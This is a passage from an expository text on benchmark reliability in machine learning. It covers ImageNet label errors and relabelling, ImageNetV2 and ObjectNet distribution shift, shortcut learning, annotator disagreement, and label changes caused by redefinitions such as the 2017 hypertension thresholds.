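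Each change to the guidelines left earlier images labelled under old rules, so the annotators are going through the images again with the final guidelines and suggestions from multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text. In an earlier trial on difficult images, annotators who disagreed with one such model, GPT-4o, ended up adopting its answer about half the time, which makes it good enough to suggest labels but not to replace the annotators.

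The published counts divide the 50,000 images as follows:

| What the image shows | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One listed class, which matches the original label | 28,685 | 57.4% |
| One listed class, which differs from the original label | 2,763 | 5.5% |
| Several listed classes, including the original label | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| Several listed classes, but not the original label | 1,387 | 2.8% |
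| No listed class | 1,886 | 3.8% |

The original label is wrong for about 12% of the images, including the 3.8% that show none of the listed classes. Several listed classes appear in 33.3% of the images. Only 57% of the benchmark fits the usual idea of the task, in which each image has one object and one correct label.

These shares depend on the annotators' rules. By Volkov and colleagues' count, only 14.9% of images have several labels in ReaL and 21.6% in the data from Tsipras and colleagues. Volkov and colleagues attribute their own higher figure to having started by labelling everything. Renaming a class to suit its pictures lowers the number of wrong labels, because some labels that were wrong under the old definition become correct. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared ReImageNet with ReaL and found that they agree on whether the original label is right for 86% of images.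 So 12% is a reasonable estimate, but adding a decimal place would overstate its precision.

ReImageNet has other limits. All the annotators have a European background (Czechia, Ukraine, Greece and Latvia) and had to learn about some classes, such as the abaya, from material online. None was a wildlife expert. The models' suggestions may have influenced them, and a mistake in the shared definition of a class affects every image in that class. They relabelled only the validation set, so models still train on the old labels. The photographs also date from 2012 or earlier, so even perfectly labelled pictures of laptops do not test whether a model can recognise newer laptops.

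### Wrong labels, missing labels and overlapping classes

Audits disagree partly because they count different things as errors. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten well-known test sets. Five workers then checked each flagged example, or a sample of them in the two largest sets. The researchers estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, from 0.15% in MNIST to about 10% in QuickDraw, a collection of doodles. For ImageNet, they confirmed errors in 6% of labels. Experts then examined some images that the algorithm had not flagged and found problems with 16% of those, which raised the estimate for ImageNet to nearly 20%. But in more than half of these additional problem cases, the original label was correct and the image needed a second label.

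A label is wrong if nothing in the picture belongs to the class. "Tiger cat" should mean a striped domestic cat, but the class contains many photographs of tigers. An expert who relabelled four classes from the weasel family for Kisel and colleagues found that 68% of the "mink" labels were right, 44% of the "weasel" labels and 32% of the "polecat" labels. Only one of the 50 "black-footed ferrets" was a black-footed ferret. Most of the others were domestic ferrets, which are not on the list of classes. Someone with enough expertise can correct such labels, or remove the image when no class fits.

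A missing label is a different problem, because the existing label is correct but incomplete. For example, "sports car" and "car wheel" are both classes, and most photographs of sports cars also show wheels. The usual remedy is to add the missing labels and accept any of the image's labels as a correct answer, which makes the test more lenient.

Overlapping classes are harder to fix because looking more carefully at the picture does not help. "Laptop" and "notebook" are separate classes, though people now use the words interchangeably. "Sunglasses" and "sunglass" are also separate. WordNet defines a sunglass as a lens for starting fires, but that meaning was lost during collection, and both classes now consist of sunglasses. An elephant with tusks also belongs in the class "tusker". The rule against ancestors did not prevent this because it only excluded overlaps that WordNet recorded. Kisel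 and colleagues list 151 classes that overlap, are parts of one another or mostly appear together. People also disagree about the boundaries of many everyday categories, but these conflicts come from the class list. Its maintainers could remove some of them by merging classes or treating two answers as equivalent.

### How label errors change a score

It is natural to assume that label errors make models look worse than they are, but they can also make them look better. Let e be the share of test images with a wrong label. On those images, let m be how often the model gives the wrong label and t how often it gives a correct answer. Everything else cancels, so

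measured accuracy − true accuracy = e × (m − t)

The score is too low for a model that recognises the objects and ignores the labelling mistakes, because its t is high and its m is low. The score can be too high for a model that has learned to repeat the mistakes, because its m is high.

Volkov and colleagues tested ten models on the images that show at least one listed class. These are six of them, with accuracy in per cent:

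| Model | Type | Original labels | ReImageNet | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Multimodal language model | 72.54 | 77.64 | 5.10 |
| Qwen3-VL | Multimodal language model | 70.95 | 77.04 | 6.09 |
| Gemma 4 | Multimodal language model | 69.48 | 74.87 | 5.39 |
| SigLIP2-g | Vision-language model | 86.74 | 88.99 | 2.25 |
| DINOv3 | Supervised | 86.49 | 87.69 | 1.20 |
| EVA-02 | Supervised | 91.33 | 91.38 | 0.05 |

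The multimodal language models gained 5 to 6 points, while the supervised models, which rely on ImageNet's own training labels, gained at most 1.2. Some of each gain comes from more lenient scoring, because any of several labels now counts as correct. But that alone does not explain why EVA-02, the most accurate model, gained almost nothing.

Judging by the published figures, the likely reason is that EVA-02 gained about as many points from wrong labels as it lost to them. It matched the original label on about 43,940 images. Where the original label was acceptable, it gave a correct answer on only about 42,570 images, so at least 1,370 of its matches must have been with wrong labels. That is a third of the 4,150 wrongly labelled images in the test. On another third, it gave a correct answer that was marked wrong. GPT-5.4 was right on 44% of the same 4,150 images, although it was well behind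 EVA-02 overall.

Northcutt and colleagues had seen something similar with older models. On the ImageNet images whose labels they could correct, the large network NASNet ranked first of 34 models by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones. The small ResNet-18 went from last to first. They took this to mean that large models learn the labelling errors more closely. The comparison probably overstates ResNet-18's accuracy, because a related network, ResNet-50, had suggested the replacement labels. Over the whole validation set, correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking.

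Missing labels can also give a model undeserved credit. Most pictures labelled "desktop computer" also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. Beyer and colleagues calculated that a model choosing at random among the correct labels would match the official one about 30% of the time. Two leading models matched it 71% of the time, which suggests that they had learned which of several correct labels was likely to be the official one, a skill that has no use outside the benchmark.

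In other cases the score is clearly too low. Kisel and colleagues counted 797 validation images that are also in the training set under a different label, so a model that reproduced its training labels perfectly would get all of them wrong. They also tested OpenCLIP, a vision-language model that compares a picture with the class names. It recognised 48% of the validation images labelled "canoe" when the class had that name, and all of them when the class was renamed "kayak".

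Label errors matter most in deliberately hard benchmarks built from images that models get wrong, because a wrong label also makes a model fail. Guo found 1,892 validation images that all 66 of his supervised classifiers missed. Of those that ReImageNet's annotators could decide, 61% had a wrong label. In ImageNet-Hard, a published benchmark of this kind, 32% of the images taken from ImageNet have no correct label. Guo rescored the best model on the images that do contain a listed class, accepting only classes that the annotators had found. This changed 26% of the model's errors to correct answers and 13% of its correct answers to errors, so its accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%.

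Annotation errors also distort benchmarks outside vision. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) examines systems that turn questions into database queries. After corrections to the questions and reference answers, one system, CHESS, gained credit for 26 answers and lost it for 4, while another, SFT CodeS-15B, gained 9 and lost 13. The uncorrected benchmark had understated CHESS's performance and overstated SFT CodeS-15B's. System rankings before and after the corrections were only weakly correlated.

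## How well do image classifiers do on new photographs of the same things?

Relabelling ImageNet corrects the labels but keeps the same photographs. A stricter check is to test the same models on new photographs of the same categories. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) did this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*. They repeated the original collection process as closely as they could so that the new images would come from nearly the same distribution as the old ones, which should have favoured the models.

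### Rebuilding two test sets

Recht and colleagues began with CIFAR-10, a benchmark of photographs 32 pixels square in ten classes, such as "airplane" and "frog". Its makers had picked the images from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures filed under search keywords. Recht and colleagues traced each CIFAR-10 image back to its keyword and drew new images in nearly the same keyword proportions. Matching the proportions mattered because each class is an odd mixture of keywords. The most common keyword for airplanes, for example, is "stealth bomber". One researcher chose candidates by following the original labelling instructions, and a second discarded any that seemed unclear. After removing near-duplicates of existing images, they had about 2,000 new test images.

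For ImageNet, the researchers built a new version of the validation set. The original images came almost entirely from the photo-sharing site Flickr, so they downloaded 208,145 candidates from there, mostly from the year after the original collection ended. Workers on Mechanical Turk viewed these in grids of 48, as the original workers had done, and picked the images that showed a given class. The grids also included some of the original validation images, so the researchers could estimate the share of workers who picked each image, called its selection frequency, for both sets. For each class they then chose ten new images with a spread of selection frequencies that matched the original set, and removed wrongly labelled images by hand. Researchers now call the resulting 10,000 images ImageNetV2.

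Every model did worse on the new images. These are some of the results, with accuracy in per cent:

| Benchmark | Model | Original test images | New test images | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (an older method) | 83.3 | 67.9 | 15.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet, 110 layers | 93.5 | 85.2 | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 |
| ImageNet | Fisher vectors (an older method) | 35.1 | 24.1 | 11.0 |
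| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |

Recht and colleagues found that accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. They compare the ImageNet loss to about five years of progress. If an answer counts as correct when it is among a model's five best guesses, the best model fell from 96% on the original images to 90% on the new ones. The winner of the 2013 competition had reached 89% on the original images.

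The ranking of the models hardly changed, and their accuracies on the old and new images lie close to a straight line. For ImageNet, in per cent, the line is

acc_new = 1.11 × acc_orig − 20.2

For CIFAR-10, the slope is 1.69 and the constant is −72.7, so each extra point on the original images went with about 1.7 extra points on the new ones, on average.

The best ImageNet classifiers now score roughly 90% on the original images. If the linear trend for ImageNet still held, they would score about 80% on ImageNetV2. But this is an extrapolation, because the models in the study date from 2018 or earlier and none scored above 83% on the original images. The trend also can't stay linear up to 100%, since a model with a perfect score on the original images would then score only 91% on the new ones.

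### Overfitting, chance or different images?

Researchers had compared models on the same test images for almost ten years, so overfitting to those images was an obvious suspect. As before, let E(p) and E(q) be a model's true error rates on the old and new distributions. The rise in measured error is then the sum of three gaps:

new measured error − old measured error = [E(p) − old measured error] + [E(q) − E(p)] + [new measured error − E(q)]

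Recht and colleagues call the first term the adaptivity gap. It is positive if developers have kept the models and settings that happened to suit the old test images. The middle term, the distribution gap, is the effect of distribution shift. The last term is sampling error in the new test set. With 10,000 images, this error is at most one percentage point at 95% confidence and two points at 99.99%, so chance alone can't explain a fall of 11 points.

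On both benchmarks, each percentage point of accuracy gained on the old images came with an average gain of more than one point on the new ones, and the leading models stayed at or near the top. Overfitting should have made accuracy on the new images level off while accuracy on the old ones kept rising, because the developers of later models had more earlier scores to learn from. However, Recht and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule out a form of overfitting that hurts every model about equally.

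The slope is weaker evidence than it looks, because accuracies bunch together near 100%. In relative terms, the error rate rose more for the best CIFAR-10 model, where it nearly tripled from 1.6% to 4.5%, than for the worst, where it roughly doubled from 16.7% to 32.1%.

Recht and colleagues also describe a scale on which the line fits better. Suppose each image has a difficulty τ, each model has a skill s, and the probability of a correct answer is Φ(s − τ), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then

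Φ⁻¹(accuracy) = (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)

The converted accuracy is a linear function of skill for any test set, so the converted accuracies on two test sets lie on a straight line. The slope is 1 if the new images are harder on average but vary in difficulty as much as the old ones. Between the worst and best models in the table, the slope is about 1.04 for CIFAR-10 and 0.97 for ImageNet. On this scale, later models kept their lead over earlier ones but did not clearly extend it. This is still evidence against serious overfitting, and it is consistent with the new images being harder. Recht and colleagues present this model of skill and difficulty as an illustration rather than the true explanation.

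The researchers checked several other explanations for the drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10. Retuning one network's settings raised its accuracy by at most half a point. About 8% of the original test images were near-duplicates of training images, but this accounted for only about 0.6 points of a typical network's drop. Adding half of the new images to the training data raised accuracy on the other half from 84.9% to 85.4% at best. Nine graduate students labelled the images that were hardest for the models, and on average scored 0.8 points higher on the new images than on the original ones. This suggests that the new images were harder for models but not for people, although the students saw only 115 of them.

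The best clue came from selection frequency. Recht and colleagues made two more ImageNet test sets from the same Flickr candidates by choosing images that workers had picked more often:

| New test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original images | 73% | −11.8 |
| Only images that at least 70% of workers picked | 85% | −3.2 |
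| The ten most-picked images in each class | 93% | +2.1 |

The researchers had checked the labels in all three sets, so the 14-point variation in average accuracy came from which correctly labelled photographs they kept. That is about as large as the range of accuracies among all the post-AlexNet convolutional networks they tested. But this didn't explain the fall on the matched set. Workers picked its images 73% of the time and the original ones 71% of the time, so the two sets should have been about equally easy.

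### Why the matched images were harder

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) argue in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the matching itself made one set harder than the other. In their analogy, pile A contains coins rigged to always land heads, and pile B contains fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the coins from pile B that landed heads every time, about one in 1,000. These coins have the same record as those in pile A, but about half of their next flips will be tails.

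Selection frequencies based on about ten workers are noisy in the same way. If eight of ten workers pick an image, the share of all workers who would pick it might be 70% or 90%. The Flickr candidates included many poor images, so a high frequency there was often luck. ImageNet's images had already passed one round of selection, so the same frequency was more likely to be an underestimate. Matching images on observed frequency therefore tended to pair an easier ImageNet image with a harder new one from Flickr.

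Engstrom and colleagues work this out for a simplified case. When n workers judge each image, a fraction n/(n + α + β) of the new test set has the intended distribution of true selection frequencies. The rest has the same distribution as the unfiltered candidates, and α and β describe its shape. With ten workers and α = β = 2, as in their illustration, 29% of the new set would be no easier than the unfiltered candidates.

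They then had 40 workers judge each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, whereas the new images had previously scored two points higher. Repeating the matching in Recht and colleagues' data with five workers per image instead of ten increased the loss of accuracy from 12 to 14 points, as expected if the explanation is right. After correcting for the noise, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that accuracy would have fallen by an average of 3.6 points (±1.5) rather than 11.7 (±1.0) if the two sets had been equally easy for people. The slope of the line also fell from 1.13 to 1.01 (±0.09). The models still showed no clear sign of overfitting, but there was no longer good evidence that better models lose less accuracy.

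The remaining 3.6 points could have several causes, which the study could not separate. There may have been some overfitting, and the photographs may really have changed. Some workers may also be more willing than others to accept any image, which the correction does not cover. The original images had also passed two rounds of judging, several years apart and perhaps by different standards, while the new ones had passed only one.

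This reply explains why the new images were harder, but the models still made about 12 more errors per 100 photographs. Both teams agree that accuracy depends heavily on how readily people recognise the object. In deployment, nobody screens the photographs for how recognisable they are, so even the uncorrected drop in accuracy may underestimate the drop that users would see.

### ObjectNet

ImageNetV2 also contains only photographs that people chose to share online, and these favour certain views. *Objaverse* (2022) points out that few people would photograph a television while crouching on the floor behind it. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) took the choice of view away from photographers by paying them to photograph household objects in arrangements that the researchers picked at random.

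For ObjectNet, each worker chose an object they owned from a short list, and a phone app told them which of four rooms to put it in, which of 50 rotations to give it and which of three angles to photograph it from. The app showed the pose with an animated box and almost never showed a picture of the object, since that could have steered workers towards typical examples. The researchers received 95,824 photographs from 5,982 workers and kept 50,000, in 313 classes. They rejected 23% of the submissions because workers had photographed a screen instead of a real object. The dataset is only for testing, and its licence forbids training on it.

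On the 113 classes that ObjectNet and ImageNet share, six networks trained on ImageNet scored 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. ResNet-152, for example, recognised only 29% of the objects. In a small pilot, seven people named the objects in each scene correctly about 95% of the time. Networks with better ImageNet scores also did better on ObjectNet, but the gap did not narrow. The six networks date from 2012 to 2018, so their scores are a poor guide to current models, many of which learn from far larger collections.

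The researchers made one exception to their ban on training and retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on ObjectNet images. Eight images per class raised its accuracy from 29% to 39%, and 64 per class raised it to 50%. In an earlier study of 11 other datasets, eight images per class had raised accuracy by about 37 percentage points on average. The network evidently had difficulty with more than ObjectNet's unfamiliar style of photograph, although retraining more layers might have raised its accuracy further.

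Barbu and colleagues attribute much of the loss to the three controls. They report that ResNet-152's accuracy differed by about 15 points between the best and worst rooms, 20 between rotations and 15 between viewpoints. These figures are probably too high. The researchers ranked the conditions from best to worst separately for each class before averaging, and a class has only about 41 photographs per room. With samples that small, chance alone would produce an average gap of more than ten points between the best and worst of four rooms. The ranking does not affect the overall loss on ObjectNet, but the evidence on how much each control contributed is weak.

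Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, disputed the size of the overall loss because ImageNet pictures usually show one object close up, while ObjectNet scenes often contain several. He drew boxes around the labelled objects in all 18,574 photographs from the shared classes and ran networks on the boxes alone. Accuracy was 10 to 15 percentage points higher than in the published results, and 20 to 30 points higher than in his own tests on whole scenes. For bananas, the class he discussed most, accuracy rose from 27% to 70%. He also found some wrong labels, and objects that people could hardly recognise.

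Borji calculated that even if cropping added 30 points to the published results, a gap of at least 15 points would remain. A later version, *Contemplating real-world object classification* (Borji, 2021), still concludes that the networks do far worse on ObjectNet. Cropping also gives a network help that it would not have in many deployments, because someone has already found the object. The cropped results better measure whether a network recognises an object, while the whole-scene results are closer to what a user would get in a cluttered kitchen.

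### Why training rewards shortcut features

Classifiers often use an object's typical background as a shortcut for recognizing it, as they may have done with military uniforms for ImageNet's spiked helmets. Borji describes a model that learns to distinguish cows from camels using images where all the cows are on grass and all the camels are on sand. It does well in training but has trouble with a cow on sand.

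An image classifier often does best on its training data by using the background. Suppose cows and camels are equally common, 95% of the cows are on grass and 95% of the camels are on sand. In one blurry photograph, the animal's shape favours "camel" by 3 to 1, but the grass it is standing on favours "cow" by 19 to 1. If shape and background are independent within each category, the combined odds are 19 to 3 for "cow", a probability of 86%. A network that ignored the grass would get more photographs like this wrong. Now suppose the network is used where both animals are equally likely to be on grass or sand. The grass no longer helps to identify the animal, so the probability that it is a camel is 75%. If the network still answers "cow", it will be wrong on three out of four such photographs.

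Training favours whichever features reduce errors on the training data. The same features help on a held-out test from the same collection, so that test cannot reveal when a model relies on shortcuts such as an object's usual room or pose. In *ObjectNet*'s photographs, the room and the pose are only weak clues to what the object is. Some shortcuts remain, since certain objects have typical colours or are more likely to be in someone's hand.

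In the extreme case, the shortcut agrees with the label throughout the training data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives a toy example in which an object's shape and its position in the picture both predicted its category. The network learned to use position, and its accuracy fell to chance once position no longer predicted the category. Both rules fitted the training data, so the network could not have learned from it that shape was the intended rule. Marcus's networks, which learned to copy even numbers and then failed on odd ones, had the same difficulty.

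Developers can look for some shortcuts by hiding the object. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (2024) describes a method that crops a small, apparently blank patch of background from each picture and tests whether a classifier can name the category from that patch alone. If it succeeds more often than chance, the background must contain information about the category.

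### Guessing which dataset a photograph came from

In a related experiment in 2011, the computer-vision researchers Torralba and Efros trained a support vector machine to identify which of 12 well-known datasets an image came from. If every dataset were a fair sample of the visual world, the classifier would do no better than chance. It did significantly better, which Torralba and Efros attributed to differences in content, photographic style and framing. They also found that a model trained on one dataset did well on that dataset but poorly on others.

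Neural networks can also tell later datasets apart, even though these are much larger and more varied. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) trained a network on a million images from each of three collections. YFCC contains 100 million Flickr images, CC contains 12 million images from across the internet, and DataComp contains a billion from a general web crawl. Tested on 10,000 other images from each, the network named the right collection 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. When Liu and He instead split a single collection at random into pretend datasets, the network learned no pattern that carried over to new images.

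Liu and He repeated the test with all 20 sets of three from six collections, and accuracy was above 80% in 16 of them. Accuracy was between 63% and 72% in the other four, which all included both DataComp and LAION, two collections from the same web crawl. A network that always recognised the third collection but had to guess between these two would score 67%. This suggests that the source of the images matters a great deal, and that a billion images from one source can still be recognisably different from another collection.

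It is less clear what the networks were recognising. Twenty people averaged 45.4% on the same task, while a tiny network with 7,000 adjustable numbers reached 72.4%. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that such a small network is unlikely to understand what the pictures show. They found that the collections typically store images at different resolutions, and that resizing them to a common size leaves faint traces. Networks could identify the source from these traces even in computer-generated images with no meaningful content. When the researchers instead grouped real photographs by content, using features from a network called DINOv2, the groups matched the collections barely better than chance.

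Their result means the 84.7% is a poor measure of how much the collections differ in content, but it does not show that their content is the same. Suppose one collection has more portraits and another has more landscapes. Grouping the images by content would separate portraits from landscapes, not one collection from the other, so it could miss the difference in proportions. Liu and He also found that features learned by predicting which dataset an image came from helped somewhat with recognising objects, which would be surprising if those features reflected only resolution.

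A network's success at telling two image collections apart doesn't show how much accuracy a classifier will lose when it moves from one to the other. Recht and colleagues trained networks to tell old CIFAR-10 test images from new ones, and the best was right only 53.1% of the time, barely better than chance. Yet ordinary classifiers were 3 to 15 percentage points less accurate on the new images than on the old ones. The networks had only 3,200 images to learn from, so more data might have revealed a difference. But a developer who runs this check on a few thousand photographs and finds no difference can't conclude that a classifier will do equally well on both sets.

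## Do real-world categories have fixed boundaries?

Researchers who collected new photographs for image benchmarks could mostly take the categories for granted, since few people disagree about whether something is a banana. Many other categories have vaguer boundaries, and some change by official decision. If people disagree about an input's label, p(y|x) can be far from both 0 and 1 even when the picture is clear. If they later settle on a different label, p(y|x) changes, which is called concept shift.

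### Cups, fruit and furniture

On the classical view, a category is defined by a set of features that all its members have and nothing else has. Lupyan (2026), in *Categorization*, traces this view to Plato and Aristotle and names Ludwig Wittgenstein as an important critic. Wittgenstein pointed out that games have overlapping similarities but no defining feature in common.

The psychologist Eleanor Rosch tested such ideas in the 1970s by asking 200 American students to rate, from 1 to 7, how good an example of furniture various items were. Chairs and sofas came first, love seats 10th, lamps 31st and telephones 60th. In 1975 Rosch and Mervis explained these differences by family resemblance. On their account, a robin is a typical bird because it shares many features with other birds and few with fish or mammals, while a penguin is less typical because it swims and has wings like fins.

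However, ratings like Rosch's can't establish that a category has a vague boundary, because they measure typicality rather than membership. People consider an ostrich a poor example of a bird but still a bird. Lupyan notes that people even rate some triangles as more typical than others, although "triangle" has an exact definition.

The linguist William Labov tested boundaries more directly in 1973 by showing people drawings of containers and asking what they were. As the containers became wider relative to their depth, people gradually switched from "cup" to "bowl". Université Sorbonne Nouvelle's *Sémantique distributionnelle*, a course handout, reproduces the formula that Labov proposed. Let a container's width be 1 + r times its depth. Everyone says "cup" up to some limit r_b, nobody does beyond a higher limit r_t, and in between

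probability of "cup" = (r_t − r) / (r_t − r_b)

Features such as a handle or a saucer make people more likely to call a container a "cup". In a hypothetical example, people call a container 1.7 times as wide as it is deep a "cup" half the time, and adding a handle raises the probability to 67%. The name also depended on the contents. People were readier to call the same drawing a "bowl" when they imagined food inside, so shape alone did not determine the label.

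In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) asked 30 Princeton students whether each of 540 items belonged to a named category, then asked them again a few weeks later. Another 24 students rated how typical the items were. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not, and gave the same answers both times. They disagreed about items of intermediate typicality, such as bookends, and often changed their own answers. The textbook chapter *Nature of Categories* puts these changes at up to 22% for borderline items. Guessing would have changed about half the answers, and the students agreed with their own earlier answers considerably more than with each other. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to reflect lasting differences between people.

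Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, reanalysed 482 of the items. For 324 of them, or 67%, between 5% and 95% of students said yes. The list included many doubtful cases, so this figure doesn't estimate how many everyday things are borderline. Hampton thinks that most objects fall clearly into one class or another. Typicality predicted about 86% of the variation in the students' yes-or-no answers, but students counted whales, porpoises and seals as fish less often than the animals' typicality ratings would suggest. This is probably because these animals look like fish but people know that they aren't.

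### What a single label leaves out

Suppose 55% of people would call a certain container a cup and 45% would call it a bowl. A benchmark with one label per image labels it a cup, the same label it gives a teacup that everyone calls a cup. A model that answers "cup" is scored as correct, although nearly half of its users would disagree.

The label depends partly on chance. If 55% of people would call a container a "cup", a majority vote of five annotators will label it "cup" only 59% of the time. Two teams of five would give it different labels 48% of the time, even if both followed the same procedure and nobody made a mistake. A majority label can also exaggerate change. If the share of people who say "cup" falls from 55% to 45%, the majority label changes although only one person in ten has changed their mind.

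Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, proposed training image classifiers on the whole spread of answers. Let h(c) be the share of people who put an image in category c, and m(c) the probability that the network gives to c. The network's loss on that image, which training tries to reduce, is

−Σ h(c) × log m(c), summed over all categories c

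Cross-entropy loss is smallest when the network's probabilities equal the shares of people who chose each label. Suppose 70% of people see a cat and 30% see a dog. A network that gives 70% and 30% has a loss of 0.61, using natural logarithms, and one that gives 99% and 1% has a loss of 1.39. If the only label is "cat", the first network's loss is 0.36 and the second's is 0.01, so ordinary training favours the overconfident network.

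To measure the shares, Peterson and colleagues had 2,571 people on Mechanical Turk sort the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images into the ten classes. After dropping 14 people who failed attention checks, they had 511,400 judgments, about 51 per image, which make up the CIFAR-10H dataset.

They then trained eight kinds of network on these images, 9,000 at a time, using either the usual single labels or the human shares. On CIFAR-10's original training images, the networks averaged 83.5% accuracy with single labels and 84.5% with human shares. On a more distant set of ImageNet photographs, where a zebra counted as a "horse" and an ibex as a "deer", accuracy was 49.4% with single labels and 51.4% with human shares. Networks trained on the shares were also far less confident when they were wrong.

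These gains in accuracy are small, and they come from networks with little training data. When Peterson and colleagues trained the networks on the usual 50,000 images before using the human shares, the networks' probabilities became more like people's, but the researchers reported only that accuracy did not fall. Shares for individual images helped more than class averages, so it mattered which images people had found confusing.

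CIFAR-10H is better evidence about blurry pictures than about vague categories. Peterson and colleagues chose CIFAR-10 partly because people label its tiny images differently. Many of these disagreements would probably disappear if people could see the original photographs. About 30% of the images accounted for most of the uncertainty.

### Is disagreement information or error?

Language researchers use the term "human label variation" for disagreements between annotators that they consider legitimate. One of their main examples is natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. According to *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), Pavlick and Kwiatkowski showed that disagreement on this task persists as more people give ratings, and that noise alone cannot explain it. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) adds that annotators differ in how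 often they choose each label, so some of the variation comes from the annotators rather than from ambiguous sentences.

A majority label hides these differences. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) cites work in which keeping each annotator's answers made a model's confidence match its accuracy more closely. It also reports that large language models capture which emotion people see in a text better than how much people disagree about it. A single label may hide similar differences in preference data, in which people judge which of several AI answers is best. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two such datasets in which annotators disagreed on more than 30% of examples, and pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases. Yet major public preference datasets either used one annotator per example or merged the answers into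 one label.

Other researchers treat disagreement between annotators mainly as noise or error, as *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) notes. They have a good case for many labels, because annotators click carelessly, misread instructions and lack knowledge. ImageNet's "black-footed ferret" class, for example, includes domestic ferrets, and no number of votes from non-experts would have made those labels correct.

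Disagreement can persist even when some people are simply wrong. If 30% of annotators believe that whales are fish, about 30% will still say so after a thousand more votes. Giving people the relevant facts and checking whether they still disagree is more informative. Biologists can settle whether whales are fish because they have agreed on what makes an animal a fish, but no hidden fact would settle whether bookends are furniture. Lupyan describes an experiment in which people saw a picture of five men of different heights. 45% agreed that one man in the middle of the range was both tall and not tall, although they could see how he compared with the others.

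People also don't always accept the criterion an expert would use. In an earlier study, Hampton asked people about an animal that had two zebra parents but looked and behaved like a horse because of a special diet. Only a third said it was really a zebra. Hampton cautions that some of them may have thought the diet had changed the animal's physical nature. Still, at least some apparent errors may come from people using a different rule, and more careful annotation would not remove those.

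### When an institution moves the boundary

Expert definitions can also change. In 2006 astronomers reclassified Pluto as a dwarf planet. According to *Nature of Categories*, some of them refused to use the new definition of a planet because it might exclude accepted planets such as Neptune. The reclassification made the label "Pluto is a planet" incorrect, although Pluto had not changed.

A blood-pressure reading has two numbers, the pressure when the heart beats and the pressure between beats. Under US guidelines from 2003, a patient had hypertension, or high blood pressure, if the first number was at least 140 or the second was at least 90. On 13 November 2017, the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association lowered these thresholds to 130 and 80. This changed the classification of a reading of 134/84 from "prehypertension" to "stage 1 hypertension".

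*Potential impacts of the 2017 American College of Cardiology/American Heart Association* cites the US estimate by Muntner and others, based on a representative sample of adults from 2011 to 2014. *Increased prevalence of hypertension in Ghana* compares the two definitions in survey data, and *Changes in the prevalence of measures associated with hypertension among Iranian adults* (Mirzaei, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2020) does the same for 10,000 people in the Yazd area. The last two columns below show what would happen to a classifier that reproduced the old definition perfectly.

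| Population | Prevalence, old definition | Prevalence, new definition | Error rate under the new definition | Share of new cases found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | 31.9% | 45.6% | 13.7% | 70% |
| Ghana | 11.5% | 30.4% | 19.0% | 38% |
| Yazd, Iran | 28.9% | 61.0% | 32.1% | 47% |

In each case the classifier goes from making no errors to making many, even though the patients have not changed. All the errors are missed cases, and their number depends on how many people have readings between the old and new thresholds.

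How much a changed definition matters depends on what doctors use a program for. The new US guideline classified another 13.7% of adults as hypertensive but raised the share who should take medication only from 34.3% to 36.2%. A program that still follows the old guideline would therefore be much further off when counting hypertensive patients than when recommending medication.

The new cutoff for hypertension does not mark a natural break in risk for every disease. *Association and impact of hypertension defined using the 2017 AHA/ACC guidelines* examined atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a large US cohort. The new definition splits the old prehypertension group, 24.3% of participants, into stage 1 hypertension (13.8%) and "elevated" blood pressure (10.5%). Compared with people with normal blood pressure, the rate of atrial fibrillation was 1.18 times as high in the stage 1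 group and 1.23 times as high in the elevated group, so the two groups did not clearly differ. The pattern might be different for strokes and heart attacks, and preventing those was a main aim of the guideline.

If old hypertension data includes the blood pressure readings, developers can easily update it by applying the new threshold. If it contains only "yes" or "no", they can't, because a "no" might stand for 118/76 or 134/84. Similarly, keeping each annotator's answers in a benchmark lets a later team apply a different rule for combining them.

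The 2016 redefinition of sepsis was harder to undo because it replaced the criteria instead of moving a threshold. Under the older definition, a patient had sepsis if doctors suspected an infection and found at least two of four signs: an abnormal temperature, a fast heartbeat, fast breathing and an abnormal white-cell count. An international task force redefined sepsis as life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by the body's response to infection. In practice, doctors look for a rise of at least two points on a score of organ dysfunction.

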